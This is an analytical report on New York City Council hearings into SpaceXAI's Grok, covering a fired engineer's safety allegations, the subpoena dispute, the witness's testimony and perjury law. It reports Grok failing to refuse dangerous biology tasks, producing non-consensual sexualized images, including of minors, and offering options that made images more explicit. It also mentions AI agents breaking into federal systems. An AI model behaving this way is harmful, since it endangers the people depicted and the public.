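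Kim knows firsthand whether he warned that Grok could help someone build a weapon, and his emails may show whether he did. Other people can test whether Grok could really have done this. LatchBio evaluated Grok 4.6 almost a year after Kim left and found that it failed to refuse about two in five dangerous biology tasks. This makes his worry look reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the Grok that Kim worked on, which was an older and less capable model with different safeguards.

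According to Kang, Kim also claimed that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. This is his vaguest allegation, and it could be among the most serious. It could mean skipping an optional test to meet a release date, which would be poor practice, or switching off a filter that blocked bomb-making instructions, which would be far worse. Until Kim or the company identifies the features, the claim rests on his word alone and is too general to check.

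Kim could not speak from experience about the wave of sexualized images that had done most to damage Grok's reputation. xAI introduced photo editing in March 2025, while he was there, but the wave began in late December, three months after he left. He had also left before xAI restricted the editing of real people's photos, abandoned the 1-in-20 limit on dangerous answers, and released Grok 4.1 and later models. A current manager should have known more than he did about these matters.

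Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and of the allegations he had raised, BKReader reported. The Council heard no competing account of the dismissal.

Kim stands to gain if people believe him, because a court may award him money and he runs an organization whose advice is more in demand when AI companies look careless. Menin has proposed giving other whistleblowers a financial interest too, through a share of the penalties that their reports lead to. Such an interest is a reason to look for confirmation, especially of Kim's accounts of private conversations, which are hard to contradict. It matters less for statements that the company could disprove from its own files. Kim's lawsuit also gives him a reason to be careful, since the companies' lawyers can use any false statement he made to the Council against him in California.

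### Three of 200

Kim told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there, BKReader reported.

This may be the easiest of Kim's claims to verify. He worked on the post-training team, so he was well placed to know who did its safety work, and staff lists and project assignments would show whether he was right. SpaceXAI could publish its own count for September 2025 without revealing how its safeguards work. For now, the figure rests on Kim's first-hand knowledge, and outsiders have no document to examine.

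Kim's figure is also narrower than it may sound, because safety training normally means teaching the model itself to refuse. The count may leave out engineers who built filters, testers who attacked new models before release, and moderators who removed posts from X. The company could therefore have had more than three people working on safeguards even if the figure is correct. It is unclear which month the figure describes. Kim worked at xAI for a year or more while the company was growing, so the ratio can't have been three out of 200 throughout.

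Three people would still be very few for this work. They would have had to prepare examples covering weapons, hacking, child safety, fraud and everything else that Grok should refuse, and to check the results each time the company trained a new model. Software can do a good deal of this, and contractors can write sample requests, so a small team isn't proof that the model was badly trained. But a team of three would have little slack if someone fell ill before a release.

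In tests, Grok's compliance with forbidden chat requests fell to about zero between Grok 4.1, which xAI released two months after Kim left, and Grok 4.20 the following April. xAI had evidently improved the model's refusals, but either a larger team or the same three people with better training data could have done that, so the results don't show how many people worked on it.

Kim's figure describes xAI in 2025, more than a year before he gave it to the Council. Since then the company has merged with SpaceX and released several new models, and neither BKReader nor Kang reports a comparable number for 2026. A useful update would count the same kind of work among the same kind of employees. A total that included X's moderators, for instance, could be many times larger than three even if SpaceXAI had added no engineers to teach Grok what to refuse.

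## How the Council made SpaceXAI appear

The Council wanted SpaceXAI to testify on 5 October, alongside its four main competitors. The company did not agree to appear until 13 October, four weeks after the first invitations.

### The invitation

Menin announced the 5 October hearing after a run of alarming news about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI agents had also broken into computer systems without authorization, including some at several federal agencies, according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). Menin convened the Council as a Committee of the Whole, in which all 51 members sit as one committee. Hell Gate's *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026) reports that the Council last met that way in 2022, over the city's response to arriving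 migrants.

Between 15 and 17 September, Menin wrote to ask the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to take part. *New York City Council subpoenas Musk's SpaceXAI over AI safety* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest timeline. Meta agreed to send a member of its senior leadership. Google and Anthropic had declined by the Council's deadline, Friday 25 September. Menin then authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta, to be delivered from 9 a.m. on Monday. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic confirmed late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was due.

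| Company | Answer by 25 September | What followed | Witness on 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Agreed | No subpoena needed | Shane Cahill, AI policy and legislation |
| OpenAI | Had not agreed | Agreed on 27 September | Morgan Dwyer, policy development and operations |
| Google | Declined | Agreed on 27 September | Alice Friend, AI and emerging technology policy |
| Anthropic | Declined | Agreed late on 27 September | Logan Graham, Frontier Red Team |
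| SpaceXAI | No answer | Subpoenaed on 28 September | None |

Several outlets reported that three of the companies agreed to testify only under threat of subpoena, but the outlets all relied on the Council for this. The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026) took it from the Council's news release of 28 September. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's reporting, attributes it to Menin. The dates support her account, since Google and Anthropic had refused a written invitation and changed their minds over a single weekend, with subpoenas ready for Monday morning. OpenAI's case is less clear, because Hell Gate reported that it had also declined at first, while Stan named only Google and Anthropic.

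SpaceXAI was therefore not the only company reluctant to testify. It differed from the others in holding out after the threat.

### The subpoena of 28 September

Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, issued the subpoena on Monday 28 September. They addressed it to Musk and to SpaceX's AI unit, and required either Musk or another representative of the unit, chosen by the company, to testify a week later.

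In a passage of the accompanying letter quoted by Stan, Menin and Ejebe wrote that the Council wanted to find out whether AI was creating new dangers that called for "immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers". These possible dangers included cyberattacks, threats to public safety, and harm to the economy, businesses, consumers and people's privacy. Menin and Ejebe also warned that the company could face penalties or other punishment under city law if it did not comply.

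The subpoena was Menin's first, although she had often talked about the power to issue them. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) noted that she had not issued one in her eight months as Speaker, even after Mayor Mamdani's administration sent nobody to a hearing on a new tax on second homes. Her predecessor, Adrienne Adams, did not subpoena the police department when it repeatedly missed oversight hearings in 2023.

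The Council had practical reasons for this restraint. If a recipient fights a subpoena and wins, later recipients have less reason to fear one. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors New York government, told City &amp; State that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing it. The threat worked on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a month later. It failed with SpaceXAI, so Menin had to find out whether the subpoena itself would work.

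### What a Council subpoena can do

Under section 29 of the New York City Charter, the city's basic law, the Council may investigate the city's property, affairs and government, and anything related to its other powers, which include passing local laws. It may do so as a Committee of the Whole or through its standing committees. Under the same section, committees may require people to attend, question them under oath, and demand documents relevant to the inquiry.

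The Council cannot enforce its subpoenas itself. If a witness ignores a subpoena to appear at a trial, the judge hearing the case can punish the witness for contempt. No judge is involved when the Council issues a subpoena, so lawyers call it a non-judicial subpoena. Section 2308 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules sets out what happens if the recipient does not appear.

First, the Council must apply to the New York State Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. The company can then respond. The judge decides whether the law authorized the subpoena and, if it did, must order the company to comply. Only someone who disobeys the judge's order risks being held in contempt, which can bring fines or jail. Under the section, ignoring the original subpoena can bring costs of up to $50, a penalty of up to $50, and liability for any damages the absence caused.

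Those amounts are negligible for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. SpaceXAI had a legal duty to appear on 5 October, but in practice it could miss the hearing and wait to see whether the Council went to court. The court step protects recipients of improper subpoenas, because a judge checks the Council's authority before anyone can be jailed for defying a subpoena. It also helps anyone who wants to put off testifying, because a contested application can take weeks or months and the losing side may appeal.

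### Objections the company could have raised

Under section 2304 of the same rules, a recipient who objects to a subpoena can, without waiting for the Council to act, ask the Council to withdraw or narrow it and then ask the Supreme Court to quash (cancel) it. The news reports mention no such request from SpaceXAI, so the arguments below are ones it could have made.

SpaceXAI's best argument against a subpoena was probably that it was based outside New York. SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, and New York courts generally cannot compel a person outside the state to testify there. This would have protected Musk in particular, unless someone served him while he was in New York. A company that does business in the state is easier to subpoena than an individual who lives elsewhere. However, in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court narrowed state courts' general authority over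 out-of-state companies, and SpaceXAI could have argued that a subpoena requires the same kind of authority. The Council would have replied that it was asking about Grok, a product offered in the city and used by New Yorkers.

The company could also have argued that the safety of a chatbot sold nationwide is not a matter for a city legislature. This argument looks weaker, because the Council published a package of AI bills on 25 September, three days before it issued the subpoena, and Menin and Ejebe's letter tied the investigation to possible legislation. New York courts also give investigators considerable latitude. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), which concerned a subpoena from the state attorney general, the state's highest court held that judges should quash a subpoena only if it obviously cannot uncover anything legitimate or seeks information "utterly irrelevant to any proper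 inquiry".

SpaceXAI could also have made two arguments from federal law. The first is that only the federal government should regulate AI, but that is an objection to a local law, and the Council was so far only asking questions. The second is that the First Amendment protects against forced speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted that argument from X against a California law that required platforms to report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. A court might have accepted a version of it for questions about what Grok is allowed to say, but it would have been much harder to apply to a question about how many people work on safety.

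Most of these objections would at best have narrowed the questions or delayed the testimony. But the geographical objection might have defeated the subpoena altogether, so the Council had a reason to prefer an agreement to a ruling.

### The hearing of 5 October

SpaceXAI sent nobody to the hearing. Accounts differ on whether it had replied to the Council. Hell Gate wrote on the morning of the hearing that the company had ignored the invitation and the threat of a subpoena. A few hours earlier, Chen had reported, citing a spokesperson for Menin, that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena but would probably not send a representative. Both reports can be right if the company stayed silent until the subpoena arrived and answered it during the following week. The spokesperson did not describe the reply, and no report gives a reason for the company's absence.

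The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive run by a civic technology group. The four other companies testified under oath. Asato described her dispute with SpaceXAI, and nobody from the company was there to respond. The three former insiders Menin's office announced before the hearing had worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so they could not speak about Grok from experience.

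The Council later compared how SpaceXAI and its competitors responded to Menin's demand that they commit to holding back models that fail safety evaluations. Bot Mutiny does not mention the demand, and the news reports do not give a yes or no from each of the four companies. Readers can check the transcript published by BetaNYC to see whether all four made the commitment, and with what conditions.

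The press paid more attention to a different question. Menin asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press story. The reported answers were these:

- **OpenAI:** Dwyer said she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was remotely acceptable. She added that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control.
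- **Anthropic, Google and Meta:** None of their witnesses gave a figure either. Menin concluded aloud that no company present could quantify the risk "of something cataclysmic happening".

Dwyer's answer comes closer than any other reported testimony to the commitment Menin wanted. It goes further in one respect, because it would stop a dangerous model before training rather than before release. But Dwyer described what companies should do in general. She did not name a test that OpenAI's models must pass or say who would decide whether the case for control was strong enough.

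Menin called Dwyer's response "flippant at best" and the companies' answers "troubling at best". She also pressed the companies on who would be legally liable if a model caused a death or serious financial harm. ABC News reported that the four witnesses said they were open to some of the Council's proposals. The witnesses set a modest standard for SpaceXAI, since they had come, taken the oath and answered questions, some of them badly in the Speaker's view.

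### The agreement to testify

Menin called SpaceXAI's absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council planned to pursue the matter in court. Eight days later, on 13 October, the Council announced that the company had agreed to testify. It scheduled the new hearing for that Friday, 16 October, at 10 a.m., before the Committee on Technology.

According to Menin, SpaceXAI agreed to appear after the Council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. She repeated the point after the second hearing, saying it had taken "a subpoena and a threat of continued legal action" to make the company appear, BKReader reported. SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment, so the public has only the Council's explanation. That explanation is plausible, since the company had ignored a polite request and missed the first date. However, the reports mention only a plan to go to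 court, not an application or a ruling. No judge decided whether the subpoena was valid, so the next company to receive one can still raise any objection that SpaceXAI did not test in court.

SpaceXAI also had reasons to settle. It had been a public company for only four months, and a court fight over whether it would discuss safety would have drawn more attention than a hearing. By settling, it avoided the risk of a court order backed by the threat of contempt, and it could still choose its witness. But it would now face the committee without four competitors to share the questions.

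De La Rosa told CNBC that she expected the company to address data privacy, safeguards and protections for whistleblowers. She thought the answers mattered more because Musk's technology was spreading through the federal government. When the Council announced the agreement, CNBC did not report who would speak for the company or whether Musk himself would testify.

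## What SpaceXAI said under oath on 16 October

SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, to answer the subpoena. She appeared before the Committee on Technology by video link, according to the EFE dispatch in Calibre800. BKReader reported that she testified under oath. Because she appeared by video, neither side had to settle whether New York could compel a Texas company to send someone.

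A government affairs manager explains a company's positions to lawmakers and regulators. Someone in that job should know the published policies well, but would normally have little to do with training a model or running its filters. Sending one therefore made it more likely that SpaceXAI's witness would answer "I don't know", and that the answer would be true. Meta, OpenAI and Google had also sent policy staff on 5 October, and only Anthropic had sent someone from a team that tests models.

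### The record of her testimony

No official transcript, recording or written statement from the hearing has surfaced. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) confirms that the company testified on Friday 16 October. The details of the testimony come from the Council's news release, which The Riverdale Press quotes, and from EFE, BKReader and Kang. BKReader includes the same statement by Menin as the release, so its account may not be fully independent of the Council's.

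Most of what the public knows about Castillo Madrid's testimony therefore comes from the institution that subpoenaed her employer. None of these accounts quotes more than a short sentence of hers, and some of her answers may not appear in any of them.

| Subject | Question | Reported answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to safety | Not reported | The company is focused on safety | General claim |
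| Sexualized images | How could Menin make one of herself despite "strict controls"? | The safety team could look into that instance | Offer to follow up |
| Devin Kim | What did she know of his dismissal and allegations? | She was unaware of them | Fact about her own knowledge |
| Privacy | Not reported | Not reported | None on record |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Not reported | Not reported | None on record |
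| AI outside human control | Not reported | Not reported | None on record |

The question about Kim is a reconstruction from her answer, since no report gives its wording.

### The company's focus on safety

The claim that SpaceXAI was focused on safety became public through Menin, who cited it to reject it. Calibre800 quotes her describing it as the company's testimony, but doesn't include Castillo Madrid's own words or any measures she listed in support.

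The claim is too general to check, because a company could make it whether it had one safety engineer or a thousand. The Council would have learned more from the number of people doing the work. Kim gave one such figure, saying that three of 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people who said xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. This is similar to Kim's figure and supports it, although he could have been one of the newspaper's sources. The two counts may also cover different work, since the Post described a team responsible for preventing major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, and Kim was talking about safety training.

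Both figures are for 2025, and Castillo Madrid could have responded with a figure for 2026. No report says that she gave one or that a Council member asked for one.

The Post also reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. If that is right, some employees were focused on safety, and the Council would have needed to ask how management responded to their warnings.

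### Menin's image

In the hearing's central exchange, Speaker Menin told Castillo Madrid that she had "created a sexualized image of herself within seconds using Grok", according to the Council's release, and asked how that was possible given Grok's "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance". BKReader reports that Castillo Madrid did not directly address the images.

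The accounts differ on when Menin made the picture. BKReader reported that she demonstrated Grok's ability during the hearing, while the release and EFE suggest that she told the committee about a test she had already done. If she did it live, the members could watch Grok respond. Otherwise, they had to rely on her account and any pictures she kept.

EFE also reported that Grok offered options for making the pictures more sexualized. Safeguards usually fail because a user finds wording that gets past them, but here Grok's own options would have led the user further. Someone at SpaceXAI may have designed the options, or the model may have generated them. In either case, the company could have screened them. Only EFE reported the options, and the published accounts do not include a screenshot or their wording.

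#### How much the test proves

One picture is enough to show that the controls had a gap, but it is harder to judge how often they failed without knowing how many times Menin tried. Suppose Grok stopped 99 percent of such requests, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success. A person who made three attempts would have about a 3 percent chance of getting at least one picture, and a person who made 50 would have about a 40 percent chance. Menin's phrase "within seconds" suggests she made only a few attempts, so success would have been unlikely if the controls were that good. Unless she tried many times and counted only the last attempt, her test is reasonable evidence that Grok let through much more than one such request in a hundred.

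Menin was also making a picture of herself, so the image was consensual. The company could have said so in its defense, but it would not have helped much, because Grok has no obvious way to verify that the user is the person in the picture without an identity check. A stranger with a photo of Menin, a public official, could presumably have made the same request and received the same result.

#### Which rule the image broke

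SpaceXAI's published limits depend on whether a person uses Grok on X, in the app or on the website, and none of the reports specifies which Menin used. The January ban on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing applied to Grok's account on X. The company's commitment on generating new images was narrower. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing only in places where such images are illegal.

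If Menin edited a photo through Grok's account on X, the result contradicts the ban on edits. If she generated a new picture in the app, the company could say it had promised to block only illegal pictures. New York's criminal law on sexual deepfakes is aimed at people who spread them without consent and with intent to harm, so a picture Menin made of herself was almost certainly legal.

The current rules for customers are broader, since they forbid sexualized alterations of real people on every Grok model. So Menin's request probably broke them, but Grok carried it out.

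#### What the offer was worth

"Could look into" is weaker than "will look into". The reports mention no deadline and no commitment to tell the Council what the team found.

An investigation could still have been useful. With Menin's account name and the time of her request, engineers could look for records of how the safeguards handled it. They might find that a filter had passed the picture because its score fell below the threshold, and the company could then set a stricter one. Or they might find that no filter had run in that part of the product, a fault the company could repair. Everything might also have worked as designed, because the company allowed pictures of that kind. In that case, only a change of policy would prevent another.

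Menin's question about how the controls could allow such a picture concerned the whole system, but Castillo Madrid treated the picture as a single case for the safety team. X Safety had similarly treated the abuse in January as a matter of individual accounts. As a government affairs manager, Castillo Madrid may not have known why a particular filter failed, but she could have told the committee which control should have stopped the picture, or whether the company tests its image tool with requests like Menin's. She could not have answered the second question from SpaceXAI's published model cards, because their results cover text.

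### What "strict controls" might mean

The phrase "strict controls" appears in the published accounts only in Menin's question. She may have been quoting Castillo Madrid's earlier testimony or one of the company's documents. No account lists the controls.

Kim told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to Calibre800 ("desnudos de buen gusto" in its Spanish text). EFE does not report whether he meant pictures of real or invented people, and none of the accounts includes a reply from Castillo Madrid. Kim's claim fits the customer policy in force when he left, which did not explicitly ban nudity. If Grok's filters applied a standard like that, they could have worked perfectly and still allowed a picture that most people would call sexualized.

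Other company documents describe Grok as deliberately permissive in places. In Grok's terms of service, the company warns that output could be sexual or violent "if users choose certain features or input suggestive or coarse language", according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Besides the "spicy" mode, SpaceX's listing documents disclosed an "Unhinged" mode, and both had reduced safety filters, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database.

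A product can have both strict controls and reduced filters. For example, a company might relax its filters for invented adults but keep them tight for photographs of real people. That approach depends on a control that separates the two kinds of picture, and Menin's test suggests that this control failed on a picture of the Speaker of the City Council. Castillo Madrid could have said whether Menin's picture came from one of the permissive modes, but nothing in the reports shows that she did.

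### Her answer about Devin Kim

Castillo Madrid's clearest factual answer was about Kim. BKReader reported that she was unaware of his termination and the allegations he had raised. Kang quotes her as saying, "I do not know about that incident", though this quote, too, may have been translated into Korean and back into English.

EFE described the same part of the hearing differently, reporting that Menin called it extremely worrying that the company's representative had avoided commenting on the dismissal. BKReader and Kang both report that the witness said she was unaware. Unlike a refusal to comment, that answer is a claim about what she knew, and emails or meeting notes could later prove it wrong. Menin may simply have regarded it as an evasion. Kang also reports that Menin told journalists afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying.

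The answer concerned only what one manager knew. SpaceX almost certainly knew about the allegations, since it was a defendant in Kim's lawsuit. But a large company's lawyers normally handle a dispute with a former engineer, and a manager in government affairs might have no part in it. It is harder to explain why nobody briefed her before she testified, since De La Rosa had named whistleblower protections as a topic in advance and Kim was the best-known person to claim he needed them.

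It is also unclear what period Castillo Madrid meant when she said she had been unaware. Kim testified at the same hearing, and the reports do not give the order of the witnesses. If he spoke first and she was listening, she had already heard at least some of his allegations when she answered, and could only have meant that she had not known of them before that day.

The Council's subpoena let SpaceXAI choose any representative. The company will find it harder to rely on one employee's lack of knowledge in Kim's lawsuit. When a party to a California case questions a company before trial, the company must put forward the people best qualified to speak on the subjects that party chooses. They must testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out. Kim's lawyers could use this procedure to ask who decided to dismiss him and why.

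### Privacy, whistleblowers and AI outside human control

De La Rosa said afterwards that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risks of rogue AI (systems that act outside human control). The Riverdale Press applied her remark to SpaceXAI in its headline. But she referred to companies in the plural, so she may also have meant the four that testified on 5 October.

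De La Rosa's remark is the only evidence of what happened on these subjects, apart from the exchange about Menin's image, which falls under guardrails. None of the reports quotes a question or an answer. Castillo Madrid may have said she did not know, or she may have given answers that De La Rosa considered too vague to count.

Castillo Madrid could have given a basic answer about whistleblowers. SpaceXAI says it complies with California's law on the most advanced AI models, which protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The law also requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. She could have said whether SpaceXAI had set up such a channel and how many reports had come through it. That would not have required discussing Kim, who left before the law took effect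 in January 2026.

On rogue AI, she could have cited the section on loss of control in the company's June safety framework. A Council member might then have asked what result would stop a release, and the framework has no figure for that.

Privacy would have been harder to cover from the customer rules alone. They forbid users to violate other people's privacy, but a New Yorker might reasonably want to know what SpaceXAI does with her conversations and uploaded photos, including how long it keeps them and whether it trains Grok on them. People in those photos may not have accounts, so they couldn't use Grok's settings to refuse these uses.

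## Why Menin and De La Rosa rejected the testimony

Menin rejected the testimony at the hearing, at the end of her remarks. ABC Color had published EFE's dispatch by 2:50 p.m. New York time on 16 October, less than five hours after the hearing's scheduled start. The Council issued a news release the same day.

### The words of the verdict

The Spanish phrases below are from the full EFE text in Calibre800. The last row is from the Council's release, which The Riverdale Press and BKReader both quote.

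| Menin's words as published | English rendering | What she was judging |
|---|---|---|
| "total y completamente insatisfactorias" | totally and completely unsatisfactory | SpaceX's explanations of its safety protocols |
| "inaceptables" | unacceptable | The same explanations |
| "poco creíbles" | hardly credible | The same explanations |
| "no es creíble y es inaceptable" | not credible and unacceptable | The testimony, in her closing words |
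| "realmente chocante, ofensivo y totalmente inaceptable" | truly shocking, offensive and totally unacceptable | Apparently the sexualized images, not the testimony |
| "simply unacceptable" | (English original) | The testimony |

Only "unacceptable" appears in both English and Spanish. Readers depend on EFE's translation for the more serious charge, that the testimony was not credible. "Poco creíbles" is milder than "no es creíble", but a translator could have chosen either for the same English sentence, so the difference probably means little.

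Menin added in the release that the testimony raised further questions and showed why governments around the world need to put AI safeguards in place. "Self-regulation is not enough," she said.

### Whose verdict it was

The New York City Council's press release carries the subheading "Hearing findings highlight need for common sense safety guardrails". "Findings" is the press office's word, and it can suggest a formal conclusion. The accounts of the hearing describe statements by the Speaker and the committee chair, but mention no vote, resolution or committee report on whether SpaceXAI's testimony was true or adequate.

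Of the Council's 51 members, the reports quote only Menin and De La Rosa judging the testimony. BKReader quotes a third member, Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams, but she was talking about how faked images of public officials threaten public trust.

Menin was not a neutral judge of the testimony. She questioned the witness, supplied the main piece of evidence from her own test of Grok, and then judged the answers. She had also just introduced a bill on AI whistleblowers, and weak testimony from an AI company strengthened the case for it. Legislators normally argue for their bills at hearings, and none of this makes her wrong, but her reasons have to be judged on their merits, not on her position.

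### The picture and the "strict controls"

Menin's first reason was that Grok had made a sexualized picture of her within seconds. One such picture disproves any claim that the controls always work, but it is unclear whether SpaceXAI made that claim, since "strict" controls can still allow some of these pictures.

Her quick success suggests that the controls failed fairly often, but one picture isn't enough to estimate how often. A single attempt could succeed even if Grok let through only 5 percent of such requests, so her test is compatible with almost any failure rate above a few percent. The Council couldn't tell from it whether Grok failed one time in 15 or every time, and those two problems would need very different repairs.

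Council staff could have measured how often Grok produced sexualized pictures without much difficulty. They could have recruited adult volunteers, sent Grok 300 requests using the volunteers' own photos, and counted the results. If 30 requests had produced sexualized pictures, the true rate for requests of that kind would probably have been between 7 and 14 percent. Staff could then have sent the same requests to the image tools of Google, Meta and OpenAI. The reports describe no such comparison, so Menin's test doesn't show whether Grok was worse than its competitors in October 2026.

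EFE reports that Menin also said the picture did not fit at all with SpaceXAI's broader testimony that it was focused on safety. This argument is weaker in general, because a company can work hard on a problem and still fail, but it has some force here. Undressing real people was the best-known failure in Grok's history, and the company had announced technical measures against it on X nine months earlier. It was the obvious image problem to concentrate on since January, and a member of the public should not have been able to reproduce something so similar in seconds.

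EFE describes Menin as visibly upset about the thousands of sexualized images of women and minors circulating online without consent. Those images are evidence of harm, but many may date from the wave in January, before the company restricted Grok. British MP Jess Asato's allegations are closer to the harm that worried Menin than the Speaker's own picture was. According to BKReader, Grok allegedly generated explicit images and videos of Asato without her consent. Menin could vouch for her own claim, but no court has yet tested Asato's.

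### Kim's evidence and the "focus on safety"

Menin's second reason was that Devin Kim, the dismissed engineer, had contradicted the company's account. He had testified that only three of 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there, and that the company found "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

Both witnesses could have been telling the truth. Kim's figure was more than a year old, and a company can neglect safety one year and take it seriously the next, especially after regulators in several countries have opened inquiries.

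Kim's evidence shifts the burden of proof to SpaceXAI, since the company apparently offered no newer number. Menin could reasonably decline to believe a general claim when the only specific evidence pointed the other way, even if that evidence was old and came from a man who was suing the company. She had good reason to call the claim unsupported, though less reason to call it false.

On one point, SpaceX's own disclosures helped her more than Kim's recollections did. According to the OECD summary of the listing documents, Grok's permissive modes had generated non-consensual explicit images, some involving minors, and the company had reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses. Software wrote the summary and may have presented allegations that SpaceX disclosed as admissions. The reserve is more informative, because under US accounting rules a company records one when it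 considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount. The total may include lawsuits unrelated to Grok, but SpaceX was evidently taking its legal exposure seriously months before its witness spoke of safety in general terms.

### The lawsuit in the news

Menin's third reason was the answer about Kim's dismissal, which she called extremely worrying. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* covered his lawsuit within a day or so of its filing on 9 June, and Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch also reported it. By the day of the hearing, the case had been public for more than four months. A manager of global government affairs follows news about her employer as part of her job, and this news was about safety, the subject of her testimony.

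The coverage made it easy for her to learn about the case, but it doesn't prove that she did. The reports don't give the date she joined the company, and June was a busy month for news about SpaceX, which sold shares to the public three days after Kim sued.

It is also unclear whether the allegations she denied knowing about were the claims in Kim's lawsuit or the warnings he says he gave his supervisors in 2025. No account reports that a member asked her directly whether she had heard of the lawsuit, and a yes or no would have been more useful to the Council than the answer it got.

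Whichever she meant, Menin was entitled to count the poor briefing against the company without deciding whether the witness was honest.

### The accusation of lying

After the hearing, Menin told reporters, "I believe she is lying even under oath," according to Kang, who wrote that the remark raised the possibility of perjury.

The quotation appears only in Kang's article, and its wording may not be exact. In the passages of the Council's release that the press quoted, Menin criticized "their testimony", meaning SpaceXAI's, but did not make this accusation. Saying that a named employee lied under oath is more serious than calling a company's testimony not credible, because it accuses her of a crime. Kang reports no evidence that Menin offered for the accusation beyond the employee's answer itself.

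### What perjury requires in New York

Under New York's Penal Law, a person swears falsely by intentionally making a false statement they do not believe to be true. Doing so in sworn testimony is at least third-degree perjury, a misdemeanor. If the false testimony is also material, meaning it bears on the subject of the proceeding, the offense is first-degree perjury, a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison. The law covers testimony before any body legally authorized to take it under oath, and it treats an affirmation as an oath.

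No account gives the wording of Castillo Madrid's oath. At a Council hearing in March 2024, staff asked witnesses to affirm that they would tell the truth and "respond honestly to council member questions", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Oath Administration for Testimony* (2024). That promise is broader than what perjury law enforces, because a witness who gives a vague or incomplete answer may fall short of it without making a false statement.

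Materiality would probably not have been the main obstacle, because the committee was considering whistleblower protections and what the company knew about its most prominent whistleblower was plainly relevant.

Proving that the answer was false would be much harder. Suppose a witness testified that 50 engineers worked on safety. A prosecutor could use staff lists to show that the number was wrong, and then argue that the witness knew it. But "I do not know about that incident" is false only if she did know about it, so the whole case would depend on what she knew on 16 October.

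Documents can sometimes settle whether she knew about Kim's lawsuit. An email from July in which she discussed it with a colleague would be strong evidence. A company-wide message that mentioned the lawsuit would be much weaker, because she might never have opened it. A colleague's recollection of telling her would not be enough by itself, since prosecutors in New York cannot prove a statement false with one witness's uncorroborated testimony.

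The exact wording would also matter. If a member asked why xAI had dismissed Kim, "I do not know about that incident" could be truthful from someone who had read about the lawsuit but didn't know what happened inside the company. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury under federal law even if it misleads, and that the questioner has to follow up. New York courts apply their own statute, but a prosecutor there would still need the exact question and answer, which the published accounts don't provide.

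Castillo Madrid's appearance by video might have added a dispute over jurisdiction. If she testified from another state, her lawyers could have argued that any offense took place there. That argument might have failed, because New York can prosecute some out-of-state conduct intended to have an effect in New York.

New York law also gives witnesses a reason to correct themselves. Retracting a false statement is a defense to perjury if the witness does so during the same proceeding, before the statement has substantially affected the proceeding and before it becomes clear that the falsehood will be exposed. If Castillo Madrid remembered after the hearing that she had heard of Kim's case, a prompt letter to the committee would have been sensible, although lawyers could dispute whether the proceeding was still open.

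The Council cannot prosecute anyone, but it could refer the testimony to a district attorney, who would decide whether to bring charges. Kang's article of 18 October and the later accounts in BKReader and The Riverdale Press mention no referral, so the accusation remains Menin's stated belief.

### De La Rosa's reason

De La Rosa complained that AI companies had not answered basic questions. The Riverdale Press quotes her conclusion about the whole industry: "It became clear to us that they cannot self-regulate" (typing error corrected). She did not accuse anyone of lying in her published remarks.

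She said the Council had given AI companies an opportunity to build trust with New Yorkers and they had failed to use it. Her phrase about companies "who do not believe they must answer to New Yorkers" fits SpaceXAI best, since only SpaceXAI had missed a hearing. But if her criticism applied equally to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it doesn't show that SpaceXAI's testimony was worse than theirs. The Council's case that it was worse then rests on Menin's reasons.

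The unanswered questions also don't by themselves show that self-regulation has failed, since a company with excellent safeguards can send a badly briefed witness. De La Rosa's conclusion makes more sense as a point about trust. When a company sets its own rules, outsiders have to rely on what it tells them about how well the rules work. If it can't explain those rules to a legislature under oath, outsiders have little basis for trusting what it says, even if the rules are good.

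Menin's claim that self-regulation "is not enough" is easier to defend than De La Rosa's "cannot", because a company may do useful work on its own and still need someone else to check it.

### The company's side

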